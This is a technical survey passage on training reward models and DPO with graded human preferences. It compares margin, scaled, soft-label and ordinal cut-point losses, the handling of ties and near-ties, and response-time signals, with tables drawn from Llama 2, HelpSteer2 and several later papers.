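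The margin formula matches the Rao–Kupper probability of a win with a threshold of m, but here the threshold depends on the rater's answer, which is what a statistical model should predict. Afsharrad and colleagues make a similar objection to all three losses, because none comes with an account of how raters choose a grade.

### The Llama 2 ablation

Meta tested the margins on its helpfulness reward model. From the highest grade to the lowest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the model scored the rater's choice higher.

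| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small margins | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large margins | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Large margins raised accuracy most on the clearest pairs, by 1.6 points, and slightly lowered it on the closest ones. This may be because the clear pairs take a larger share of each update. When the preferred response already scores 2 higher than the other, the margin raises the gradient weight of a "significantly better" pair from 0.12 to 0.73 but leaves that of a near-tie unchanged. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on distinct responses matters most for improving the chat model, so the small loss on close pairs may be acceptable.

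The average gains are 0.4 and 0.5 points, on a test set of at most 14,000 pairs. If two of these reward models disagreed on a tenth of the pairs, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 0.27 points, and both gains would be smaller than two standard errors. That calculation leaves out variation between training runs, and Touvron and colleagues report no repeated runs. The gain on the clearest pairs is more believable because it appeared with both sets of margins.

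Margins also pushed the test scores towards two extremes, as a histogram shows, and large margins did so more strongly. The loss should have this effect. With a true gap of 3 and a margin of 3 on every label, the fitted gap settles at about 5.9. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts. Changing the KL penalty β would not undo this one, because the margins widen clear gaps but not the closest ones.

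Meta dropped the margin a year later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to diminishing improvements as the data grew, but gives no figures.

One plausible reason for the diminishing gains is that a large dataset already shows which gaps are big by how consistently one kind of response beats another, so the grade adds little. The team also filtered out pairs with similar responses before training the reward model, so the two recipes differ in more than the loss.

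### NVIDIA's matched comparison

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compared the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same 6,766 training pairs and 352 validation pairs. NVIDIA trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for one pass over the data in batches of 128, or about 53 updates. It tested the trained models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The overall score is the average accuracy over four categories.

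| Starting model | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| The same model, first trained to predict helpfulness scores | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The second starting model scored 93.0 before it was trained on any preference pairs, so only the scaled loss improved on that score. With the first starting model, the scaled loss beat the plain loss by 3.2 points on the hard chat pairs and 2.7 on safety, but trailed it by 1.9 on reasoning.

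NVIDIA's explanation is that scaling the loss uses the strength of a preference without requiring the winner to lead by any particular amount. With a margin of 3, the loss is still 2.13 when the winner leads by 1, and the researchers suggest that such a high loss can lead the model to "optimize away from the correct predictions". This can't happen on the pair itself, because the gradient still pushes the winner's score up. Any harm would have to come through other pairs, whose scores shift as training pushes to widen a lead that was already in the right direction.

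The two losses also treat bad mistakes differently, which seems more important. If the model scores the loser of a "much better" pair 3 points above the winner, the scaled loss gives the pair a gradient weight of 2.86, while the margin loss gives it 1.00, its upper limit.

The researchers also expect scaling to be more robust to labelling errors, since raters make more errors on slight preferences. Their guidelines support giving those labels less weight. "Slightly better" was for responses that did not differ in correctness or instruction following, and raters were told to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied responses, so some of these labels result from a rule about length.

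Scaling's 1.2-point lead is probably more than noise in this setting, since scaling beat the plain loss from both starting points. With 2,985 test pairs, each overall score has a standard error of roughly half a point, though comparing models on the same pairs reduces the error in the difference. When NVIDIA removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench and retrained its best model, the score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. This was a single retraining, but it suggests that shifts of 0.4 points are ordinary. NVIDIA also used RewardBench scores to choose among three learning rates and up to four checkpoints per run, which inflates all the results and makes the ranking depend partly on luck. The 0.3-point difference between the margin and plain losses is too small to show that either is better.

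The advantage disappeared when NVIDIA built the same three losses into DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the responses, the plain version scored 40.4, the margin version 41.1 and the scaled version 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with confidence intervals of nearly 3 points on either side. These differences are too small to rank the three versions, although the paper names scaled DPO as the best. Reinforcement learning with the best reward model scored 57.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 85.0 on Arena-Hard, so the training method mattered far more than how DPO used the grades.

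### Soft labels at Apple and elsewhere

Apple used soft labels for the reward models behind its assistant. Gunter, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, describe a loss that sets a high win probability for "significantly better" and lower ones for the other three grades. They say it worked better than Llama 2's margin loss, but give no figures in the main text. Apple's raters also graded each response separately for instruction following, conciseness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and the team used those grades in an extra training term.

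Soft labels might help even without grades. *GRAM* (2025) gives every pair the same softened target, a technique called label smoothing, and reports that this was critical for its reward models, though earlier work had found little benefit for language models. A fair test of Apple's method would compare its four graded targets with one fixed target. If the fixed target did as well, the benefit would come from limiting the model's confidence, and the grades would be unnecessary.

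A soft-label target of 0.75 for "slightly better" is right if other raters would pick the same winner three times in four. That target corresponds to a lead of 1.10, while the 58.6% repeat rate for "slightly better" choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would correspond to a lead of only 0.35. This is weak evidence, from few pairs, that the usual targets may be too high.

Developers with several votes per pair can instead estimate the target from those votes, as *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) suggests, but with three raters the estimate can take only four values.

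*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that soft labels on ambiguous pairs did not help a reward model tell similar responses apart, while a margin helped slightly. Soft labels did make the model learn less from ambiguous and incorrect preferences, and the model performed better on normal data. A soft label reduces the effect of a label that may be wrong, but it adds no information about which response is better.

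### DPO with an offset

*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) adds a margin to DPO. The loss is −log σ(d − Δ), where d is the DPO reward difference and the offset Δ grows with the gap g between the two responses' quality scores.

Most of their experiments use Δ = log g, which treats near-ties very differently from the way Llama 2's margins do. A gap of 1 gives an offset of 0, which is plain DPO, and any smaller gap gives a negative offset. Training starts at d = 0, where the gradient weight is σ(log g) = g/(1 + g). A pair with a gap of 0.1 therefore starts with weight 0.09 instead of plain DPO's 0.5, so the method down-weights near-ties as well as requiring a larger d for clear pairs.

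In the first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using scores from a sentiment classifier. They tried many values of β and kept the results that no other model beat on both sentiment and KL divergence. The offset version produced all of these results with 5,000 preference pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000. In the second experiment, they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model to avoid toxic text. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, plain DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset version nearly halved it. With 10,000 pairs, the offset version's share of the best results fell from 100% to 57%. This drop fits Meta's report that margins helped less as data grew, although Meta's dataset was more than a hundred times larger.

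Another test suggests that the treatment of near-ties contributed to the gains. When the offset was the gap itself, and so never negative, the film-review model still beat plain DPO. But it reached a reward of 0.8 at a KL divergence of about 1, compared with a divergence of 0.4 for the logarithmic offset. The two offsets also differ on clear pairs, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of near-ties.

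These scores came from classifiers. The only experiment with human grades used Reddit summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale, and it left out pairs with equal ratings. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries of 100 posts at five sampling temperatures, and preferred the offset version's 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above 50%. This is weak evidence that an offset helps with human grades.

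### Later comparisons and current practice

Afsharrad and colleagues made the broadest later comparison of the three hand-set losses, using them as baselines for a method that learns the size of each grade. They trained three smaller models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
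| HelpSteer2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral-7B | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr-7B | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 |
| HelpSteer3 | Mistral-7B | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr-7B | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 |

Each loss scores highest in at least one setting. With Llama, soft labels trail margins by 8 points on HelpSteer2 but lead by more than 3 on HelpSteer3. Scaling has the best average on this benchmark, at 76.8 against 75.4 for margins, but margins have the best average on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, at 62.8 against 62.0. Each setting has only one score and no error bars, so these reversals look more like variation between runs and settings than lasting differences between the losses.

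The experiment trained its models for eight passes over the data, although NVIDIA had found that more than one pass caused overfitting and much poorer results. The scores may therefore partly reflect how well each loss works when a model is overtrained. The benchmark tables also omit the plain loss, so they don't show whether any of these ways of using the grades works better than ignoring them.

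Recipes from 2025 and 2026 have not settled on one method. *HelpSteer3-Preference* trained its conventional reward models with the scaled loss because of NVIDIA's earlier result. Lambert writes that most reward models use only the standard loss, and that margins are more common in DPO-style methods. In those methods, the margin often comes from a reward model's scores, so human grades aren't needed. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) had already tried something similar for reward models, setting each margin from the model's own confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the margin loss as a common extension, but its formula uses the same margin for every pair and so doesn't use the grade.

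## Can the size of each grade be learned instead of set by hand?

Margins, loss weights and soft-label targets depend on someone's guess about how much more "much better" means than "slightly better". Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, estimates the size of each grade from the labels.

### Cut-points on the line of reward differences

The Rao–Kupper model is the three-grade case of this method. As in that model, the rater perceives the reward difference d plus logistic noise, and the grade depends on where the perceived gap falls among a series of cut-points. HelpSteer's seven grades, counting zero, need six: −c₃, −c₂, −c₁, c₁, c₂ and c₃. A perceived gap between −c₁ and c₁ is a tie, one between c₁ and c₂ makes the first response "slightly better", and so on outwards. If a grade has lower cut-point a and upper cut-point b, then

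P(grade) = σ(b − d) − σ(a − d).

The first term is 1 for the highest grade, which has no upper cut-point, and the second term is 0 for the lowest grade, which has no lower cut-point.

Suppose the positive cut-points are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. At d = 1, the probability that the first response is labelled "slightly better" is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.245. The table gives the probabilities of the other grades. Grades with positive numbers favour the first response.

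| d | −3 | −2 | −1 | Tie | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.135 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.195 | 0.135 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.058 | 0.107 | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.258 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.107 | 0.318 | 0.500 |

Training minimises −log P(observed grade), adjusting the cut-points and the reward model together. Each label pushes d with strength σ(a − d) + σ(b − d) − 1, which is zero when d is halfway between the two cut-points. In this example, a "slightly better" label therefore pushes d towards 1. If d is already 2, the label pushes it down with strength 0.44. A tie pushes d towards zero.

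The margin loss has no upper cut-point. The perceived gap exceeds a value a with probability σ(d − a), so if m is set at a grade's lower cut-point, the margin loss −log σ(d − m) is −log P(this grade or higher). This loss keeps falling as d grows, so it never penalises a model for putting a "slightly better" winner ten points ahead. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their own margin losses represent passing a threshold, not choosing an exact grade. The margin loss and the ordinal likelihood coincide only for the top grade.

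The all-threshold loss is an alternative that doesn't come from a probability model. It adds up one logistic penalty for every cut-point:

Σ −log σ(d − c) over cut-points below the grade, plus Σ −log σ(c − d) over those above it.

A reward difference on the wrong side of three cut-points incurs three large penalties, so the loss grows with the number of grades the model is off by.

Estimating cut-points from data is not new in statistics. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) fits a version with normal noise to the choices of 303 students who compared six universities in pairs and could answer "no preference". The estimated cut-point is 0.153, which implies that students would express no preference between two equally attractive universities about 12% of the time.

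Cattelan notes that people may use only part of a scale, and that statisticians have allowed for this by giving groups or individuals their own cut-points. This could matter for HelpSteer3, because annotators from its two vendors used the scale differently.

### Why the cut-points need a penalty

Afsharrad and colleagues applied the method to reward models and found that the training has no natural stopping point. For a "slightly better" pair with a reward difference of d = 1 and cut-points at 0.5 and 1.5, the observed grade has probability 0.24. Doubling the reward difference and both cut-points raises the probability to 0.46, and multiplying the original values by ten raises it to 0.99. If every training pair falls between the right cut-points, the model can always reduce the loss by scaling up the reward differences and cut-points together, without learning anything new about the responses.

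Real labels conflict, which would normally limit this growth, but a large network that sees one label per pair can memorise many of them. Without a penalty, the cut-points and rewards kept growing throughout training, so Afsharrad and colleagues added λ times the sum of the squared cut-points to the loss. The best λ ranged from 0.1 to 5, depending on the model and dataset. At 0.1, the cut-points sometimes jumped between stable values, and the researchers excluded checkpoints from those transitions. The model learns the grades' relative sizes, but someone still has to choose λ, which influences the overall scale of the rewards.

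### Results on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the learned cut-points with the three hand-set losses on both datasets, using the Llama, Mistral and Zephyr models. Their best version minimised the negative log-likelihood with symmetric cut-points, so "better" covers the same range of gaps whichever response wins. The table compares its average accuracy (%) with that of the best hand-set loss in each setting.

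| Training data | Base model | RewardBench: learned | RewardBench: best hand-set | RM-Bench: learned | RM-Bench: best hand-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | 84.3 | 80.2 (margin) | 65.1 | 65.7 (margin) |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 77.9 | 80.0 (scaled) | 64.7 | 63.0 (scaled) |
| HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 | 80.7 (soft label) | 63.7 | 62.7 (soft label) |
| HelpSteer3 | Llama | 80.7 | 80.5 (soft label) | 67.6 | 67.3 (scaled) |
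| HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 74.9 | 75.6 (scaled) | 60.1 | 62.0 (margin) |
| HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 76.4 | 73.0 (scaled) | 61.5 | 60.9 (margin) |

Learned cut-points win seven of the twelve comparisons. On RewardBench, a hand-set loss is better for Mistral on both datasets and for Zephyr on HelpSteer2. The test is hard because each comparison is with the hand-set loss that did best, which a developer wouldn't know in advance. Averaged over the six settings, the learned version scores 78.5 on RewardBench, against 76.8 for scaling, the best single alternative. On RM-Bench it scores 63.8, against 62.8 for margins.

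Another experiment in the paper suggests how much these single-run scores can vary. The researchers randomly moved training labels up or down by one grade and retrained the Llama model on HelpSteer2. The RewardBench average was 84.3 with clean labels, 80.8 with 75% of labels moved, and 84.6 with all of them moved. Moving more labels should not improve the score, so the 3.8-point difference between the last two averages may be mostly chance, and most gaps in the table are smaller than that.

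The researchers conclude that the learned cut-points compensate for the errors, but the experiment is better evidence that a reward model can tolerate imprecise grades and randomly chosen winners for ties as long as the clearer winners are right. Moving a label by one grade never reverses a winner. It can turn "slightly better" into a tie or "better", and it gives every affected tie a random winner. Replacing labels with completely random grades lowered the average substantially, to 75.7 when half were random.

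Ties may also give the learned version an advantage unrelated to the size of the grades. The ordinal likelihood can use HelpSteer2's many ties, but the scaled loss gives them no weight. The paper lists the baselines' margins, weights and targets only for pairs with a winner. Training the ordinal model with and without the ties would be a fairer test.

The all-threshold loss scored lower, averaging 75.3 on RewardBench and 60.7 on RM-Bench. One possible reason is an indexing error in the paper's formula, which puts each positive grade one interval too low. The printed formula gives a tie the same loss as a "slightly better" label for the first response. If the training code has the same error, the results are weak evidence of how well the method works.

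### Fewer and smaller errors

The paper also compares the learned version with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, the plain version ranked 433 RewardBench pairs wrongly and the learned version ranked 282 wrongly, 35% fewer. This is good evidence for using grades and ties in some form, but it doesn't show that learned sizes beat hand-set ones.

When the plain model was wrong, it scored the worse response higher by 3.83 on average and by up to 20. The ordinal model's errors averaged 0.50 and never exceeded about 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that smaller errors make the reward safer for reinforcement learning. However, the penalty on the cut-points keeps all of the ordinal model's reward gaps small, including the correct ones. Dividing the plain model's rewards by eight would shrink its average error to about 0.48 without changing any rankings. It is more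 useful to compare each model's errors with its own typical gap, because a developer can offset a uniform change of scale with the KL penalty β.

### Predicting the exact grade

A model with cut-points can also predict the grade itself. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the Llama model predicted the exact grade for about 55% of pairs and came within one grade for about 85%. On the 448 held-out HelpSteer2 test pairs, the corresponding figures were only 29.7% and 72.5%. HelpSteer3's grades may be easier to predict because they are more clustered. If the HelpSteer2 test set has the same mix of grades as the full dataset, always answering "tie" would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs and within one grade for about 55%. The model has learned something about the strength of preferences, but its exact grades are unreliable.

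Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether a developer could train with a hand-set loss and add the cut-points afterwards. On HelpSteer2, this approach got at most 16.1% exact accuracy and 48.7% within one grade, worse than always answering "tie". They conclude that the rewards and cut-points must be learned together, but they fitted the later cut-points to the same pairs on which the reward model had trained for five passes. By then the model had probably memorised many of those pairs and separated them more widely than new ones. Fitting the cut-points on pairs that the model had never seen would take little compute and might work much better.

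### Grades as shares of the population

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) suggests defining the size of each grade in the instructions, instead of learning it or leaving raters to interpret the words. For example, "slightly better" would mean that 75% of people prefer the first response. Each label then becomes a number from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and serves directly as the soft-label target.

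Their theory requires the average label for any pair to equal the share of the population that prefers the first response. Suppose that share is 80%. If raters can only pick a winner, 80% must pick the first response. With a tie option, 60% could pick the first response and 40% could call a tie, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With five grades at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, 80% could call the first response "slightly better" (0.75) and 20% could call it "better" (1).

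With enough data, all three sets of labels lead to the same reward model, because the soft-label loss depends on the labels only through their average. Finer grades have less random variation, which matters when data is limited. In this example, the variance of a label is 0.16 with two grades, 0.06 with three and 0.01 with five. A developer could turn any finer label back into a win or loss by flipping a weighted coin, so a two-grade label is like a finer label with noise added.

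Liu, Pan and colleagues use this argument to prove that finer grades never increase Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a tighter guarantee that a model's performance on the training pairs will carry over to new ones.

This condition is hard to meet, though. Rao–Kupper raters violate it if, when forced to choose, they go by the gap they perceive, because adding a tie option then lowers the average label. At d = 1 and ν_RK = 3, it falls from 0.731 to 0.683. Raters also cannot directly know what 75% of people think.

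The researchers tested the theory with simulated labels. They took an existing reward model's win probabilities for about 77,000 pairs, softened them to resemble human disagreement, and generated labels that met the condition exactly. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent for two small models, averaged over five runs.

| Base model | Two grades | Three grades | Five grades | Exact probability |
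|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.7 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82.4 | 85.8 | 85.8 | 87.0 |

Nearly all the improvement from finer grades came from adding a tie option, but the simulated raters used it in an unusually helpful way. For a pair where the first response had a win probability of 0.8, the two-grade labels were wrong 20% of the time, while the three-grade labels were always "first better" or "tie" and so never picked the wrong winner. Human raters who can choose a tie still pick the worse response quite often, so the option should help less with them.

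### Changing the share of ties

In a second experiment, Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share labelled as ties. They gave each tie a soft label of 0.5.

| Share of ties | Llama: similar pairs | Llama: RewardBench | Gemma: similar pairs | Gemma: RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 76.6 | 93.6 | 83.2 |
| 25% | 93.4 | 76.7 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
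| 50% | 93.4 | 75.5 | 95.3 | 82.8 |
| 75% | 92.7 | 77.5 | 95.2 | 82.4 |
| 100% | 34.3 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 49.3 |

On held-out pairs from the same dataset, every mixture beat training without ties by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Results on RewardBench were mixed. The best share of ties was 75% for Llama and 25% for Gemma, and most differences from the tie-free model were about as large as the variation between runs. Models trained only on ties learned to give all responses the same score, so their rankings were useless.

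Ties also made the models less overconfident. With 25% ties, the loss measured against the original reward model's probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma.

When 75% of the pairs were ties, they had replaced 24,576 decisive pairs with almost no loss of accuracy. Ties may be nearly as useful as wins, or about 8,000 decisive pairs may already have been enough for these models. A developer who has already collected the labels faces a different choice, because dropping the ties wouldn't supply new decisive pairs. The simulated ties also differ from many human ones. A pair with a win probability of 0.8 had a 40% chance of becoming a tie, so many simulated ties had a fairly clear winner.

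Liu, Pan and colleagues argue against using Rao–Kupper for reward models because its tie parameter needs tuning and a five-grade version would need more parameters. Learning the cut-points largely answers this objection, but soft labels are still simpler.

### Comparing one preference with another

A rater who struggles to say how much better one response is may find it easier to say which of two preferences is stronger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, turn such comparisons into margins for DPO. If the preference in one pair is stronger than in another, the loss is

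−log σ(d_strong − d_weak).

The weaker pair's current gap acts as the margin for the stronger pair. The researchers treat that margin as fixed during training, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. They also limit the margin's size and calculate it with a slowly updated copy of the model to keep training stable.

Their main experiment used UltraFeedback's existing scores to decide which preference was stronger. They formed twice as many comparisons as there were preference pairs, either by matching pairs at random (random sampling) or by making every pair the stronger side equally often (iterative sampling). The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B, averaged over six runs. The last column compares the responses with those of plain DPO, using a larger reward model as the judge.

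| Method | Accuracy on test pairs | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2 | 75.5 | — |
| Margins from the scores | 71.9 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| Loss scaled by the scores | 72.1 | 77.1 | 53.7 |
| Comparisons, random | 71.1 | 78.9 | 62.4 |
| Comparisons, iterative | 80.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 |

Random sampling produced the best responses, even though the margin method used the actual scores. This may be because randomly sampled margins are automatically on the same scale as the model's own gaps, whereas margins taken from scores may be too large or too small.

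The two sampling methods also treat near-ties differently. Only the stronger pair in each comparison receives a direct update, and a near-tie is rarely the stronger one under random sampling, so random sampling gives near-ties much less weight. Iterative sampling trains on near-ties as often as on clear pairs. The model trained this way classified more of the close test pairs correctly, but it did worse on the clear ones and gave worse responses. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to noisy weak preferences.

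They repeated the experiment with 5,000 preferences and had GPT-4.1-mini compare them. Random sampling won 62.2% of comparisons with plain DPO, while margins from the scores won 56.9%. Results on RewardBench differed little. Some comparisons between preferences were ties, and the researchers discarded them. People might also find many of these comparisons difficult, but neither experiment tested human raters.

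### Response times and agreement

Developers can also infer the strength of a preference from how long a rater takes to choose. The drift-diffusion model from psychology describes a decision as noisy evidence accumulating until it reaches a limit on one side or the other. The larger the reward difference d, the faster the evidence tends to reach the correct limit. In the model's simplest form, a decision at d = 3 takes about 60% as long on average as one at d = 0. *Preference Learning with Response Time* and similar work use this model because it reduces to Bradley–Terry when the times are ignored. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) extends the approach to raters with different tastes.

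In practice, the time a rater takes to choose also depends on reading speed and the length of the responses. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, and only within groups such as one rater's judgments. It trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps and to score every chosen response above the rejected one. For a group with only one pair, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

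In simulations, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to reach the same performance. However, response times did not help on the human labels in MultiPref. Raters also had to record their reasons and how strong their preference was, which may have obscured the time they spent choosing.

Ranking pairs by how much MultiPref's four annotators agreed worked much better. It raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark, by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry, and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. That saving only helps developers who already have several annotations per pair, since collecting four would cost far more than it saves.

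Kaufmann and colleagues also tried using the raters' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear. The gain was 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance over 30 runs. They attribute the small gain partly to noise in the stated strengths and partly to the method, which can only learn from groups that contain both labels. Like many other developers, they discarded the ties, but they suggest that future versions could use them as evidence of a small gap.

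## Does discarding near-ties improve the trained model?

Meta's filter for Llama 3 kept only pairs that raters had marked "better" or "significantly better". Applied to Llama 2's grades, the same filter would have dropped at least a third of the helpfulness test pairs. Meta could replace the pairs it discarded because it kept collecting new preferences. It also got usable data from some unhelpful tool-use comparisons. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, when both candidate messages had major problems, annotators edited one instead of choosing between them.

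Recipes from 2025 and 2026 more often use a model to measure the gap between responses. In the conventional pipeline, according to *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a reward model scores several responses to each prompt, often five, and the developer pairs the best with the worst. For *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues had GPT-4o rate responses from 0 to 6. The winner had to score at least 5, and the loser normally had to score at least two points lower. A popular version of UltraFeedback sets no minimum gap and pairs the highest-scoring response with a random one of the other three, which can leave exact ties in the data.

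### Training on close pairs alone

The simplest experiment is to train one model on close pairs and another on the same number of clear ones. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* did this for reward models in 2024. The researchers trained ten reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, each with the pairs in a different order. They defined the strength of a preference as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, averaged across the ten models. They sorted the training data by strength into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group.

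Reward models trained on the two weakest groups did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate. The other six groups were clearly useful, although the strongest was not the best. This seems to support discarding the weakest 40%, though only the third and fourth groups, where the average lead was around zero, look like near-ties. In the two weakest groups the lead was negative, meaning that the reward models favoured the response the rater had rejected.

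Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for DPO in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They split UltraFeedback into three parts by the gap between the scores a language model gave the two responses, then trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 random pairs from each part. Models trained on pairs with wider gaps did better on AlpacaEval 2.0.

They also trained on 2,000 pairs with identical scores, where the recorded winner was arbitrary. Llama's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for a bias towards long answers, fell from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good and to 2.9% when both were bad. Mistral's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% with good pairs and to 3.3% with bad ones. These small changes in opposite directions suggest that the models learned little from exact ties.

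Xiao and colleagues controlled the comparison more tightly. They sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model and built 21 datasets, each with one pair per prompt. Two of these datasets used the same winner for each prompt, a response scoring about two standard deviations above the prompt's average. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.6% when trained with losers one standard deviation below the winners, and 48.2% with losers four below. The two datasets differed only in their losers, so the gap in win rate must be due to the choice of loser or to chance.

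Pairing the best response with the worst gave a win rate about 3 points below the top result. The researchers suspected overfitting, because that dataset also had the lowest training loss. They trained 84 models from four starting models, and none did worse than the model it started from, so even the closest pairs did no visible harm.

These results support replacing a close pair with a clear one for the same prompt if the developer can sample more responses. They don't show whether to discard close pairs the developer already has, which depends on what those pairs add to the clear ones. The results also don't contradict the theory that close pairs are the most informative about reward differences, because that theory assumes raters who follow the Bradley–Terry rule, whereas a model chose the winners in both DPO experiments.

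### Why a score filter also removes mislabelled pairs

To check its strength measure, *Secrets of RLHF* used GPT-4 to label the held-out pairs and compared GPT-4's labels with the original ones in groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the strongest pairs, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero and 16.4% of the weakest.

If the weakest pairs were true ties, GPT-4 and the rater should have agreed about half the time. They agreed on 16%, which suggests that most of these pairs had a clear winner but were labeled the wrong way round. Flipping the labels in the two weakest training groups improved the reward models trained on them, which fits this explanation. However, GPT-4 and the reward models may share some biases, so a few of these apparent errors could be sound human judgments.

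A filter that requires the recorded winner to lead by some amount removes both near-ties and clear pairs that raters labeled wrongly. Suppose 400 of 1,000 pairs have a true gap of 0.2, the other 600 have a gap of 3, and raters follow the Bradley–Terry rule. Raters will pick the worse response in about 180 of the close pairs and 28 of the clear ones. An accurate scorer will give the recorded winner in each of those 28 pairs a lead of −3. If the developer keeps only pairs with a lead above 1, the filter removes these 28 mistakes along with the 400 near-ties.

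Once the model has learned the gap of 3, each wrong label has a weight of 0.95 in the gradient and each correct one has a weight of 0.05, so the 28 wrong labels together have about as much weight as the 572 correct ones. If the filtered model does better, the reason may be that filtering removed these mistakes. A developer could check by filtering only on the size of the gap, regardless of which response scores higher, which would remove the near-ties but keep the 28 mistakes. Llama 3's filter on human grades would also keep them, unless the raters had marked their mistaken preferences as slight.

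*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used a separate reward model to score the pairs in several open preference datasets. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the reward model scored the recorded winner higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the remaining pairs are probably near-ties, while others reflect mistakes by the labeller or the reward model.

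Djuhera and colleagues then built their own dataset from pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label. They kept pairs with small score gaps but removed poor prompts and many pairs whose preferred response scored low. The first version was 37% smaller than the best existing dataset and gave slightly better average results (54.2 against 54.0 for Llama and 60.5 against 59.6 for Qwen), but both models got worse at following instructions and writing code. Adding about 20,000 pairs, mostly on maths and code, raised the averages to 56.0 and 62.1 and more than reversed those losses.

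The filter changed the mix of tasks as well as the quality of the labels. Discarding ties could also change the mix, because ties are more common on easy and factual prompts.

### Discarding close pairs from a larger dataset

Pang and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on the clearer UltraFeedback pairs, ordered from the widest gap to the narrowest. For the closest pairs, they then either continued with DPO, left them out, or switched to supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred response without using the rejected one.

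The dataset had 7,387 pairs (12.1%) with a score gap below 0.5, the closest group. *TODO* counted a matching share of identical scores in a version of UltraFeedback with one pair per prompt, so most of these pairs seem to be exact ties with an arbitrary winner.

Fine-tuning on the preferred responses in these pairs gave a clearly better length-controlled win rate than discarding the pairs, with little loss in the ordinary win rate. Pang and colleagues conclude that close pairs often do harm under DPO. One possible reason is that DPO only rewards raising the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. The model can do this while lowering both probabilities, as long as the rejected response's falls faster, and this seems to happen more often when the responses are similar. Fine-tuning raises the preferred response's probability directly, and if two responses are equally good,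 it hardly matters which one the model imitates.

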